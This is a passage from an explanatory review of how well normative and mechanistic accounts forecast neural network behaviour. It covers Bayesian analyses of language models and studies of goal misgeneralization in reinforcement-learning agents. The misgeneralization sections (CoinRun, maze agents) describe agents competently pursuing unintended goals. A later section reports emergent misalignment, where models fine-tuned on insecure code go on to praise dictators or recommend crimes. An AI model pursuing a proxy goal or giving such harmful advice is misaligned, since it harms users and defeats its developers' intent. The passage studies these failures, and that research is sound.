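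A forecast of which rule a network will follow can be nearly as detailed as a normative forecast, since the nesting rule implies an answer for every string. But only three networks followed that rule perfectly, so some of the answers it implies would be wrong for the others. A forecast of whether a model will be correct determines its answer if there are only two options, as with the prices, but a forecast that it will name the wrong country for a city doesn't specify which country. A ranking of classifiers doesn't imply any particular output, or even a level of accuracy.

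The mechanistic forecasts have a different advantage in that they can distinguish individual networks, which a Bayesian ideal can't do. This hardly matters when all the networks end up close to the ideal, as many did in the Markov-chain experiments, but it matters when a change of seed alters the rule a network learns.

None of these studies compares its circuit-level forecast with a normative forecast for the same networks and inputs. Their scores can't be compared indirectly either, because an AUROC and a KL divergence measure success at different tasks. The single attention layer with rescaled inputs comes closest to a direct test. But the formula that forecast its failure describes the trained layer and is also the best function the layer can compute, so the forecast can be credited partly to each kind of explanation.

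The evidence on normative and circuit-level explanations doesn't overlap, partly because of the tasks studied. The bracket strings were outside the support of the training distribution, so a normative prediction for them needs an extra assumption about which rules are likely. For the language model, nobody can write down the distribution that would define the ideal predictor. Sequences from a known source avoid both problems. Gibson and colleagues have already traced circuits in small networks trained on such sequences, so comparing the two kinds of explanation on the same inputs looks feasible there.

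## Does knowing the reward predict which goal an agent pursues in new situations?

The networks discussed so far predict, classify or restore their inputs. In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent acting in an environment, and training changes the weights so that the agent's actions earn more reward. The agent's policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does. The obvious normative forecast, that a well-trained agent will do whatever earns the most reward, may fail in new situations because two goals can earn the same reward throughout training, just as two bracket rules can agree on every training string. An analyst then can't tell from the reward which goal the agent will pursue later.

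### A coin at the right-hand end

The best-known example comes from a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it. The agents start at the left end of a level, have to get past enemies and obstacles, and earn 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only reward. A program generated the levels so the agents couldn't memorize a route, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Going to the coin and going to the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward.

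The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that earned reward in training but is not the intended one. It differs from a capability failure, in which an agent dies or gets stuck.

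Counting how often an agent collects the coin understates the failure, because an agent heading for the end of the level often runs into the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

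A little variety in the training levels can greatly change which goal an agent pursues. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. The reward for reaching a coin was the same in all these experiments, so the change in the distribution of levels changed the agents' behaviour.

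Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one or that provide more frequent feedback. An analyst might therefore have predicted that the agent would learn to move right, since that doesn't require recognising a coin. But moving to the wall at the end also fits the training data, and the reward does not favour either goal.

The researchers made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall or to move right. Their agents have two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, with no discernible difference between levels with and without a coin there. An analyst who used these estimates to infer the agent's goal would forecast that the agent stops at the wall. The agent went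 through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. In this experiment, both the reward and the critic's estimates, the most obvious internal signal, led to the wrong forecast.

### When training fits two goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a training environment as having goal-environment ambiguity if two goals have exactly the same optimal policies under every distribution used in training. Suppose an environment has this ambiguity, and that in some new situation every policy that is optimal for the second goal earns far less of the intended reward. The paper proves that if a training procedure may return any agent that is optimal in training, it may return one that pursues the second goal in new situations.

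They apply this to a system that learns to judge whether code is correct. If a human engineer labels the training code without mistakes, the system earns the same reward whether its goal is to give the correct label or the label the engineer would give. The two goals lead to different labels on code whose errors are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, because a misgeneralizing agent exists and the assumptions don't exclude it. It also doesn't establish how probable misgeneralization is. Real training procedures are more likely to produce some optimal agents than others, and Langosco and colleagues saw the same kind of failure across several random seeds. So the theorem shows that the reward alone can't guarantee which goal the agent will pursue, which depends on the network's inductive bias.

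Exact ambiguity is rare in practice, since a few training levels usually distinguish the goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows that these few levels may not be enough for training to produce an agent that pursues the intended goal. For example, suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training levels. If the reward for a level lies between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. A training procedure that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore stop at this policy. If the cheese is usually elsewhere in deployment, the same policy could fail nearly every time. A predictor can likewise make large errors on rare inputs with little effect on its average loss.

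In their experiments, the outcome varied widely between tasks. With ordinary training, agents in two of three maze games misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third game, 1% was enough to prevent this. The theorem proves only that misgeneralization is possible when such levels are rare, so these thresholds had to come from experiments.

Knowing the reward better predicts which goal an agent will pursue if the training objective is changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training that minimizes the highest expected regret an adversary can cause by choosing the levels. Regret is the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible policy. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until the mouse has to look for it. They prove that if a policy is within a small margin of the optimum for this objective,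 its average reward is within the same margin of the best possible under any distribution of the available levels. Knowing the reward is therefore enough to predict that such an agent will pursue the intended goal.

Actual adversaries are weaker than the one in the proof. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of levels, all the adversarial methods tested generalized correctly, but most failed when such levels were rarer. In a game with keys and chests, one method failed to identify the levels that distinguish the goals because it estimated regret badly, and it did worse than ordinary training.

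The goal an agent pursues also depends on how long it has trained. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend a Bayesian theory of learning to policies. The posterior over policies weighs regret against complexity, and regret counts for more as experience accumulates. They therefore predicted that agents would move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. They tested this by placing the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent at first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. The theory correctly predicted the direction of this development, but an analyst would have to know how far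 training had progressed to predict where a particular agent would go.

### A known reward and an unknown model of the world

Even if we know that an agent pursues exactly the reward we gave it, its behaviour in a new situation also depends on what its internal model of the world implies about the consequences of its actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can infer about such an agent from its choices and their results. They represent the agent's internal model as a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from other variables and unobserved background factors. An intervention sets one variable to a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

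They make three generous assumptions: the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its model, the observer can measure that utility, and the agent's model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. They call an agent "grounded" if it meets the last condition.

Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, called A and B here. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Patients belong to five equally common types, which neither the system nor the observer can see. The system is then used for patients who take a second drug that sets blood pressure to 1 for everyone. The table gives the outcomes under A and B, in that order, according to two possible internal models.

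| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training (both models) | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit everything that happens in training. With the drug, a system that has learned model 1 chooses treatment B, and one that has learned model 2 chooses A. The observer knows the goal and all the training data but can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

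The models disagree on types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1 in training, so the data contain no information about how they would respond. Types 1 and 4 did have a blood pressure of 1, so both models must make the same predictions for them. Treatment B works for these two types, who make up 40% of patients, and might work for everyone. Treatment A works for type 4 and fails for type 1, so its success rate is between 20% and 80%. B's advantage over A could therefore range from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

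An observer can rule out treatment A only if B is better even in the worst case. When the system has no other information about the patient, Bellot and colleagues' condition reduces to

$$P_B(\text{good outcome},z)+P_A(\text{bad outcome},z)>1$$

where $z$ is the value set by the intervention. The first term is the share of training cases given treatment B that had this value and ended well, and the second is the share given A that had it and ended badly. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the condition fails, some model that fits the data makes A at least as good a choice, so no cleverer analysis of the same data could rule it out.

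Neither share can be larger than the share of patients who had blood pressure $z$ before the intervention. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the forecast is therefore safe only when the intervention sets blood pressure to a value that already occurred in more than half of the training cases. Suppose $z$ occurred in 80% of them, and among those patients B always worked and A failed for three quarters. The shares then add up to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so B is better by at least 0.4, whatever the system's model implies about everyone else.

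The paper also shows that observing an agent grounded in several environments gives tighter limits. But if the agent learns only that some variable will behave differently, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. The limits also widen if the agent pursues a substitute for the measured utility. If at least 90% of the outcomes that are good by the measured utility are also good by the substitute, the worst case for B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. With no known relation between the two, the worst case is −1, the lowest possible value, so observing the agent puts no limit on it.

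These limits come from treating every model that fits the data as equally possible, however contrived. A real network may be far more likely to learn some models than others, and Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about the causal structure already narrow the range. The theorem therefore limits forecasts that use only behaviour and utility, and adding facts about the learner or its internal mechanisms could still improve them.

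### What 298 maze agents preferred

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to learn such facts. Brown and Young trained convolutional networks to find an object in small mazes. In each training stage, the rewarded object had a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and a fixed shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Some agents had one stage, and others had a second stage with the same goal or a different one. The basic experiment had 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents. Further agents, trained with an unrewarded distractor object in the maze, brought the total to 298.

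The researchers then gave each agent mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if any. The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair. The training reward does not determine these choices. For example, an agent trained to find a red cross has never had to choose between a blue cross and a red ring.

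The agents' choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and using the difference between two scores to set the odds that the agent would choose one object over the other. Under this model, an agent that chooses a cross over a ring 73% of the time and a ring over a diamond 73% of the time should choose the cross over the diamond about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

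Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Early goals also persisted, so knowing only the latest reward was not enough to predict an agent's preferences. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had earned any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and limited how much the agent came to value the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained on the red cross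 alone.

### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young's method for forecasting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten adjustable numbers and simulates training on those. The first step is to describe each object by its features, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros for the rest. Call this list $\phi$. The object's value to the simulated agent is

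$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

where $w$ holds the ten numbers and $S$, the saliency matrix, determines how strongly each of them affects each feature. The probability of choosing an object is proportional to $e^{v}$, and the option of reaching neither object has a fixed value of zero.

The next step is to simulate a training stage. Let $p$ be the probability that the simulated agent reaches the rewarded object. The method repeatedly adjusts $w$ in the direction that most increases

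$$p+\tau\,h(p)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when $p$ is one half. The second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and $\tau$ sets its weight. With no distractor and enough steps, the rewarded object's value settles at $1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43 and a probability of 81%. If there is a second stage, it starts from the $w$ that the first stage produced. Finally, the resulting values give a forecast for every pair of test objects.

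A simplified case shows why the simulation reproduces the effects of earlier training. Suppose all features are equally salient, every value starts at zero, and a stage ends when the values of the goal's colour and shape add up to 2. Each stage then adds half the difference between 2 and their current sum to each value.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
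| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, the agent already values red at 1 when the second stage begins, so it needs only 1 more. Half goes to red and half to the cross. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage acts on it. The cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of the two shapes.

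When features differ in salience, training raises the value of the more salient feature more. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Training on a red cross therefore mostly raises the value of crosses, and training on a red diamond raises the value of red somewhat more than that of diamonds. This matches what the two agents did. The matrix can also make training on one feature change the value of another, which Brown and Young call feature confusion.

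### How well the simulation forecasts

The method has 57 constants, shared by all 298 agents: 55 entries of the saliency matrix, $\tau$ and a starting value for $w$. Brown and Young chose the constants that minimized the average KL divergence between the observed and forecast choices. They then tested the method on training sequences left out of the fit, including kinds of sequence that the fit had not covered.

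| Forecast | A quarter of the sequences left out | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Order of stages ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No feature confusion | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

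The transfer to two-stage training is the most impressive result. The constants came only from agents with a single goal, yet the forecasts for agents with two goals had about half the error of the equal-odds baseline. Considering only the last stage made the forecasts clearly worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made almost no difference on the first test. The order does affect preferences, but it explains little of their overall variation.

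For comparison, the researchers gave each agent its own score for every object, fitted directly to its observed choices. This takes 7,152 numbers and has an error of 0.092, the lowest possible for any method that describes an agent's preferences by one score per object. Latent policy gradients, which uses 57 numbers, had an error of 0.151 when fitted to all the data. This is about 79% of the way from the error of predicting equal odds to the lowest possible error.

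These are real forecasts for the agents left out, but a sceptic could object that Brown and Young had studied the agents' preferences, including the persistence of early goals, before they presented a method that reproduces them. As with the bracket networks, leaving agents out of the fit doesn't remove this problem. They also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, with a single random seed, though they argue that the many similar sequences serve much the same purpose as repeated runs.

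### Reward plus fitted salience

This explanation resembles a normative one because it derives preferences from the reward without examining the network's weights or activity. It differs in that the best solution to the training task doesn't determine those preferences. An agent that always takes the shortest route to the red cross is optimal in training whether it would later prefer blue crosses or red rings. The simulation predicts which it would prefer by modelling how the agent learns. Without a distractor, the simulation makes the smallest change to the ten numbers that gives the goal its required value, which assumes that learning makes small changes.

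The saliency matrix also contains facts about the learner that can't be derived from the reward or the mazes. Brown and Young measured these facts by fitting the preferences of other agents with the same architecture, so their method can forecast a new agent's behaviour only after many similar agents have been tested on unfamiliar pairs. They attribute shape's strong influence to convolutional networks, so a different architecture would probably need a new matrix. The fitted constants in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula have a similar role.

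None of the published comparisons includes a version of the method that treats all features as equally salient, which would come closest to a forecast from the reward and training history alone. Without that comparison, we don't know how much of the method's success comes from the simulated pursuit of reward and how much from the matrix. This version would be easy to compute because the fitting procedure starts from equal salience.

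The method also depends on listing the right features, and a network may not divide objects into colours and shapes as people do. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze and traced this preference to individual colour channels. Yellow combines the red and green channels of the images the agents receive, so an agent can detect the yellow line through either one. In mazes with black backgrounds, agents trained on the yellow line split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, although many had no strong preference.

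These agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. An agent's choice between the red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. So an agent's behaviour on one unfamiliar pair can help predict its behaviour on another, even where knowing the reward can't. Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each use a single channel, which avoids this ambiguity, but we can't tell from their design how much other differences between seeds matter.

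Such differences can be rare as well as large. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. All 512 had the same reward, architecture and training procedure, so nobody could have used those facts to predict which agent it would be.

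## What have normative accounts forecast about language models?

Language models usually go through both kinds of training discussed so far. In pre-training, they learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then turns them into assistants, often by rewarding good answers. The empirical next-token distribution is undefined for nearly every new prompt, so researchers have based their forecasts on general properties of the ideal predictor rather than on its exact predictions.

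### Exact tasks with improbable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that language models do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks with an exact answer. GPT-4's uneven letter counting is one example. Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet.

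A model that decodes such a message looks for a probable continuation of its prompt. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second how common the message is as text. For a model that knows the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong message, so the second has no effect. A model with imperfect knowledge gives wrong messages some probability. Suppose the right word fits the coded text 20 times as well as a wrong one. The right word wins by 20 to 1 if the two are equally common, but the wrong word wins by 5 to 1 if it is 100 times as common.

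McCoy and colleagues took 100 probable sentences from a news service. They made a less probable set by swapping some words for unlikely ones of the same length, and a very improbable set by shuffling the words of those altered sentences. On a shift cipher with a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the very improbable ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. Some of its errors were fluent sentences with little relation to the encoded text. With a shift of 12, for example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

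They also forecast that rare tasks would be harder than common ones of equal complexity. Shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which people do to hide spoilers online, is about 60 times as common in internet text as shifting each letter 2 places. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both decoded the 13-place shift much more accurately.

A vaguer rule, that models do worse on whatever they have seen less often, would forecast most of this too. But the Bayesian argument also forecasts that the answer's probability should matter more than the question's, because only the answer's probability enters as a separate factor. This also proved correct. When GPT-4 encoded sentences instead of decoding them, so that the question varied in probability, its accuracy ranged only from 21% to 11%. GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect of the question's probability. All these forecasts predict which of two cases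 is harder but not the accuracy on either, and they apply only where a model makes mistakes.

### Does the effect survive training for reasoning?

One possible remedy is having the model write out its steps before it answers. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) found that even then, accuracy on shift ciphers was substantially higher when the answer was probable. Accuracy generally fell as the shift increased, as expected if each extra step adds a chance of error, but it jumped at the popular shift of 13. Next-word prediction explains the effect of probability and the jump, but not the general decline.

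OpenAI's o1 was a stronger test because it had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their earlier tests on a preview version. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It was far better than earlier models at rare tasks and at first seemed about as good at them as at common ones, but its accuracy was close to 100% on several tasks, which left little room for a difference to appear. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all start with the letter i, o1 was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first, although it was almost perfect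 at both.

McCoy and colleagues consider all of this consistent with their approach. OpenAI optimised o1 for reasoning, so it should do well on exact tasks, but it probably also learned to predict text, so it should stay somewhat sensitive to probability. This is reasonable, but it weakens the forecast. The two objectives have opposite effects here, and McCoy and colleagues don't specify their relative strength, so almost any reduction in sensitivity to probability would have fitted.

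Evidence on later models is less direct. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) uses ciphers with different shifts to test a method for generating better instructions, on both ordinary and reasoning models. The method helped most with uncommon shifts, which suggests that these still left the most room for improvement. The original tests do not seem to have been rerun on the strongest models of 2026. A model that can run code could decode any shift exactly, so the forecast would no longer apply to it on this task.

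Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for a related effect inside models. They found that a single direction in a model's output layer encodes how common each token is in general. A model's prediction can then be written as

$$p(\text{token}\mid\text{context})\propto p(\text{token})^{\lambda}\,L(\text{token})$$

where $p(\text{token})$ is the token's overall frequency, $L$ contains everything else, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the model relies on frequency. If one token is 100 times as common as another, its advantage from frequency alone is a factor of 10 when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a factor of 1.6 when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

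Simple algebra can split any prediction into a form that resembles Bayes' rule, so the evidence is in how $\lambda$ changes. It fell as a coherent passage went on, stayed high when the researchers shuffled the passage, and jumped back up when they switched to another article midway. Larger models generally had lower values, and reasoning models had lower values than the models they were built from. These results support the idea that models fall back on common text when they are uncertain, and that more capable models do so less. But the frequency of single tokens is a much cruder quantity than the probability of a whole answer.

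### The martingale test

A more ambitious hypothesis is that language models learn from the examples in a prompt by Bayesian inference. Because a language model's prior is unknown, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduces a test for a property that Bayesian inference has under every prior.

The test requires exchangeable data, which means data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. Suppose a model has received $n$ tosses and continues the sequence with tosses of its own. Its prediction may rise or fall after each one, but if it treats the tosses as exchangeable, its average prediction must stay where it was:

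$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)$$

for every $k$. This is the martingale property. The rule $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$ has it. After one, one, zero it gives 0.60. If the next toss is a one, the prediction rises to 0.667, and if it is a zero, it falls to 0.50. The average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.60. A predictor that rose to 0.80 instead would have an average of 0.68. It would have become more confident of ones merely by generating its own data, which contain no new information about the coin.

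Passing this test proves little, since a predictor that always outputs 0.5 passes, and so does one that outputs the observed proportion of ones. A clear failure is more informative because no choice of prior can explain it.

Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4 on three kinds of synthetic data: coin tosses, numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and short statements about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. They sampled many continuations from each model and checked whether certain averages lay within the range produced by a reference Bayesian model. When the models saw 50 tosses and generated 25 more, most passed, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated on the normally distributed numbers, as did both models tested on the patient data.

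Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as the number of observed tosses grew. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference implies, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. The researchers concluded that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

Some failures on long continuations are to be expected from any approximation, as the researchers recognise. If a model makes an error on 1% of tosses, it has a 22% chance of making at least one in 25 tosses and a 63% chance in 100. The researchers therefore concentrated on short continuations, where the failures are stronger evidence.

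The test also differs from the training objective. The ideal predictor of internet text doesn't have to treat a string of zeros and ones as coin tosses, because most such strings online come from other sources, so a model could match that ideal and still fail the test. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that models do Bayesian inference for the experimenter's intended task than against the claim that they approximate the best predictor of their training text.

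### Replies to the test

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Models given coin flips broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and their errors came mainly from poorly calibrated priors. Such priors can't explain the earlier failures, because the martingale test allows any prior.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) also found errors in the updates themselves. They showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 100 coin flips one at a time. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a uniform prior gives a 0.745 probability of heads on the next flip. Any reasonably smooth prior gives nearly the same, so a much higher prediction would be hard to attribute to the prior.

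Another reply is to accept the failures and measure how much they worsen predictions. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measure the extra loss that results when a model's prediction depends on the order of its examples. Suppose the Bayesian answer is 0.6, and a model answers 0.5 for one order and 0.7 for another. The average of its two answers is right, and using a single order adds an expected loss of only about 0.03 bits. A model can therefore violate exchangeability and still predict nearly as well as the Bayesian ideal.

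In tests on binary sequences with 256 examples, two Qwen2.5 models had extra losses of 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction. Most sensible predictors nearly agree after so many examples, so the results on short prompts are more informative. On short prompts, the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequencies, which give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet appeared.

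In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five separately sampled answers. Kim and colleagues point out that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Users normally receive the first answer, which the model gives before its probabilities have settled.

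The newest results depend on whether a model can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models evidence about fictional proteins, with invented names and random probabilities so that the tasks could not resemble anything in the training data. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed exact posteriors where a formula existed and, with code, closely approximated the others.

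This result only weakly supports the original hypothesis that training on next-word prediction makes a model's immediate predictions Bayesian. The models succeeded by writing down Bayes' rule and working through the arithmetic, which is applying a method they had learned. Their immediate predictions still went wrong.

### Post-training as evidence about a character

Post-training adds objectives other than predicting existing text, so forecasts about assistants need a further argument. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposed one in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). They argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires modelling the people in it. In their account, post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine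 how the finished system behaves.

To forecast the effect of training on an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, an analyst asks what sort of character would give that answer, and expects the Assistant to become more like that character. If $c$ is a character, we can write this as a posterior:

$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

The response to a new prompt is then an average over characters, weighted by this posterior, just as the coin predictor averages over biases.

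In a hypothetical example, three characters, a competent helper, a careless programmer and a malicious one, have prior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. When a user asks for ordinary code, they write insecure code 1%, 30% and 50% of the time, respectively. When a user explicitly asks for insecure code, all three comply equally often. The table shows the posterior probability of each character after ten training examples of insecure code, treated as independent.

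| Character | Prior | Ten examples, no request for insecure code | Ten examples, insecure code requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent helper | 90% | below 0.1% | 90% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 95% | 1% |

The code can be identical in both cases. It is strong evidence about who wrote it unless someone requested it, in which case it is no evidence. If the malicious character also gives harmful advice about medicine or politics, the model in the middle case should start to do the same.

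However, the forecast depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If we assume that a careless programmer writes insecure code 60% of the time instead of 30%, the posterior probability of carelessness after ten examples is 98%, and we should expect sloppy work rather than malice. An analyst who already knows that the model turned malicious can easily choose probabilities that produce that result.

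Taken literally, the formula also predicts that the model will act as a single character nearly all the time, but experiments have not found this. Under the formula, if one character is only 1% more likely than another to give each answer, 6,000 independent examples multiply the odds in its favour by about $10^{26}$.

### Emergent misalignment

The insecure-code example comes from an experiment that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call such a broad change after narrow training emergent misalignment.

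According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight questions that the researchers had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The second figure is the better estimate of how far the change spreads. The effect largely disappeared in the most important control, where the model was fine-tuned on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course.

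*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the basic experiment on four model families, with secure code as the control. Another model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
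| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The effect is large in every family. But fine-tuning the two Qwen models on harmless code also lowered their scores, so the harmful content doesn't account for their whole drop. Secure code changes the answers themselves, so it is a weaker control for testing the persona account than the security course, which changes only what the answers imply about their author.

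Marks and colleagues cite several related findings. Explicitly asking for insecure code in the training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevents the broad misalignment. A model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as though it were the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

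The persona account explains all of these results well, but it did not forecast them. Marks and colleagues describe what their model "predicts", but the experiments came before their post, and several of the results had surprised researchers. As far as the published record shows, nobody derived the forecast in time, although somebody could have, since the general idea that language models simulate characters dates from 2022 at the latest.

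Some of these results also have simpler explanations. With inoculation prompting, every training prompt contains a request for insecure code. The model may just learn to show its new behaviour when it sees such a request, and the test questions don't contain one. The Pangolin result is harder to explain without some representation of a character, because nothing in the training data rewarded answering in German.

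### Inconsistent personas

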